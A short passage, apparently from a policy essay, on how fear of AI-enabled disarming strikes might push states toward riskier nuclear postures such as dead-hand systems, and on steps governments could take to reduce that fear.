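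States could also respond in ways that preserve deterrence but make accidents more likely. They might drive missile trucks faster, or let junior officers launch if contact with the capital fails. Goldstein and Salib fear that more countries would build dead-hand systems. A desperate state might threaten to set off a hidden nuclear stockpile on its own territory, large enough to damage the world's climate. A missile shield could not stop this, because it would not involve missiles. These measures would make a successful disarming strike less likely, but each would also remove some of the people or delays that could stop a nuclear war from starting by mistake.

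Governments can reduce this fear without knowing how good AI will become. Lalwani recommends checking nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, keeping communication open with rivals, and being careful with public claims about racing to build a wonder weapon. Leaders may promise that AGI will bring dominance to win funding at home, but rivals' nuclear planners will hear those promises too.
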